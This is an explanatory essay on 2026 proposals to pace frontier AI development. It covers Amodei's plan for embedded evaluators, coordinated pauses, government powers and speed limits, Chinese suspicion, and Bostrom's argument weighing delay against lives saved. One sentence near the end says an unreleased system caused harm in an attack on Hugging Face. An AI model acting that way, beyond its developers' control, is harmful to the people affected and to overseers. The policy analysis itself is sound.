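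In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and added that "progress will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If faults take six months to find, an extra year allows two more rounds of finding and fixing them.

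His plan starts with embedded evaluators. These outsiders would have much the same access as employees, check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

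METR's review of Anthropic suggests what such evaluators could do, but also shows that a company can keep much of their evidence from the public. Evaluators can help people find faults sooner, but they can't slow anything down unless a company or government acts on what they report.

Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would protect people from their faults but would not slow recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

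### Who should set the pace?

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to get developers to pause when a model fails a safety test. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause. They could hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model failed. Or the law could require them to run the tests and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. The 2026 pauses were voluntary, and Amodei wants to move towards agreements and laws.

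A voluntary pause is hard to sustain because competitors may keep going. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now stop only if it had a significant lead. An agreement among companies to slow down would reduce the pressure to continue, but competition law may prohibit it. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

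In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's progress could help the leader keep its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

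Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the necessary powers before they need them, because AI progress could outrun normal lawmaking. Their proposals include:

- making companies report how much of their AI research is automated and how fast their models are improving
- having outsiders test models before companies use them internally
- limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period
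- preparing ways to pause particular AI research work in data centres, and to check that everyone is keeping to an agreement

Ord lists similar options, such as a limit on monthly progress or compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability. A speed limit needs a reliable measure of speed, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on the assumptions used. A company near the limit could choose the assumptions that suited it. Rules about specific precautions, such as testing a model before using it for research, would be easier to enforce.

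Governments could also misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Other countries may suspect similar favouritism. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so before agreeing to slow down, the Chinese government would have to believe that the United States was slowing down too.

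### What had changed by December

President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, and the American side announced a channel for reporting incidents. These measures may help people find faults earlier, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models.

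In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five elements for a law and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front while setting a good example. He argues that it encourages other companies to race as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he considers even those practices inadequate.

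### What delay costs

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean that some people die whom it could have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to those who say that building it would kill everyone: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, all of whom will die eventually without much better medicine.

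In a simplified version of the argument, the best delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or end death, with a 20% chance of killing everyone if people build it today. If each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the number of survivors is highest after a delay of eight years, when the risk has fallen to about 3%. If each year removes only a hundredth, any delay loses more lives than it saves.

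Bostrom's own models also account for factors such as quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

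The result depends heavily on what superintelligence could do for people. Faster research would still have to wait for many drug trials, so it might save lives years later than the models assume. If ordinary medicine could greatly extend life in the meantime, fewer people would die during the wait, and Bostrom accepts that the best date could then be decades later.

Bostrom also leaves out people not yet born. If their lives count, extinction would be vastly worse than a few years' delay, and even a small reduction in the risk could justify waiting. In a forum version of the paper, he says that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider such factors. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström finds the paper's support for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race could kill him before he reaches 65, so even someone who counts only people alive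 today can reach the opposite conclusion if they expect the risk to be high.

Unlike an early pause, Bostrom's late pause would let researchers study the system they are worried about instead of a weaker one. But people would have to recognise the right moment to stop, and a laboratory could already be using the system to build its successor. Even an unreleased system can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Competitors would also have to stop, because a rival four months behind that kept going would reach the same level four months into the leader's pause. A one-year pause would therefore require every developer less than a year behind to stop.
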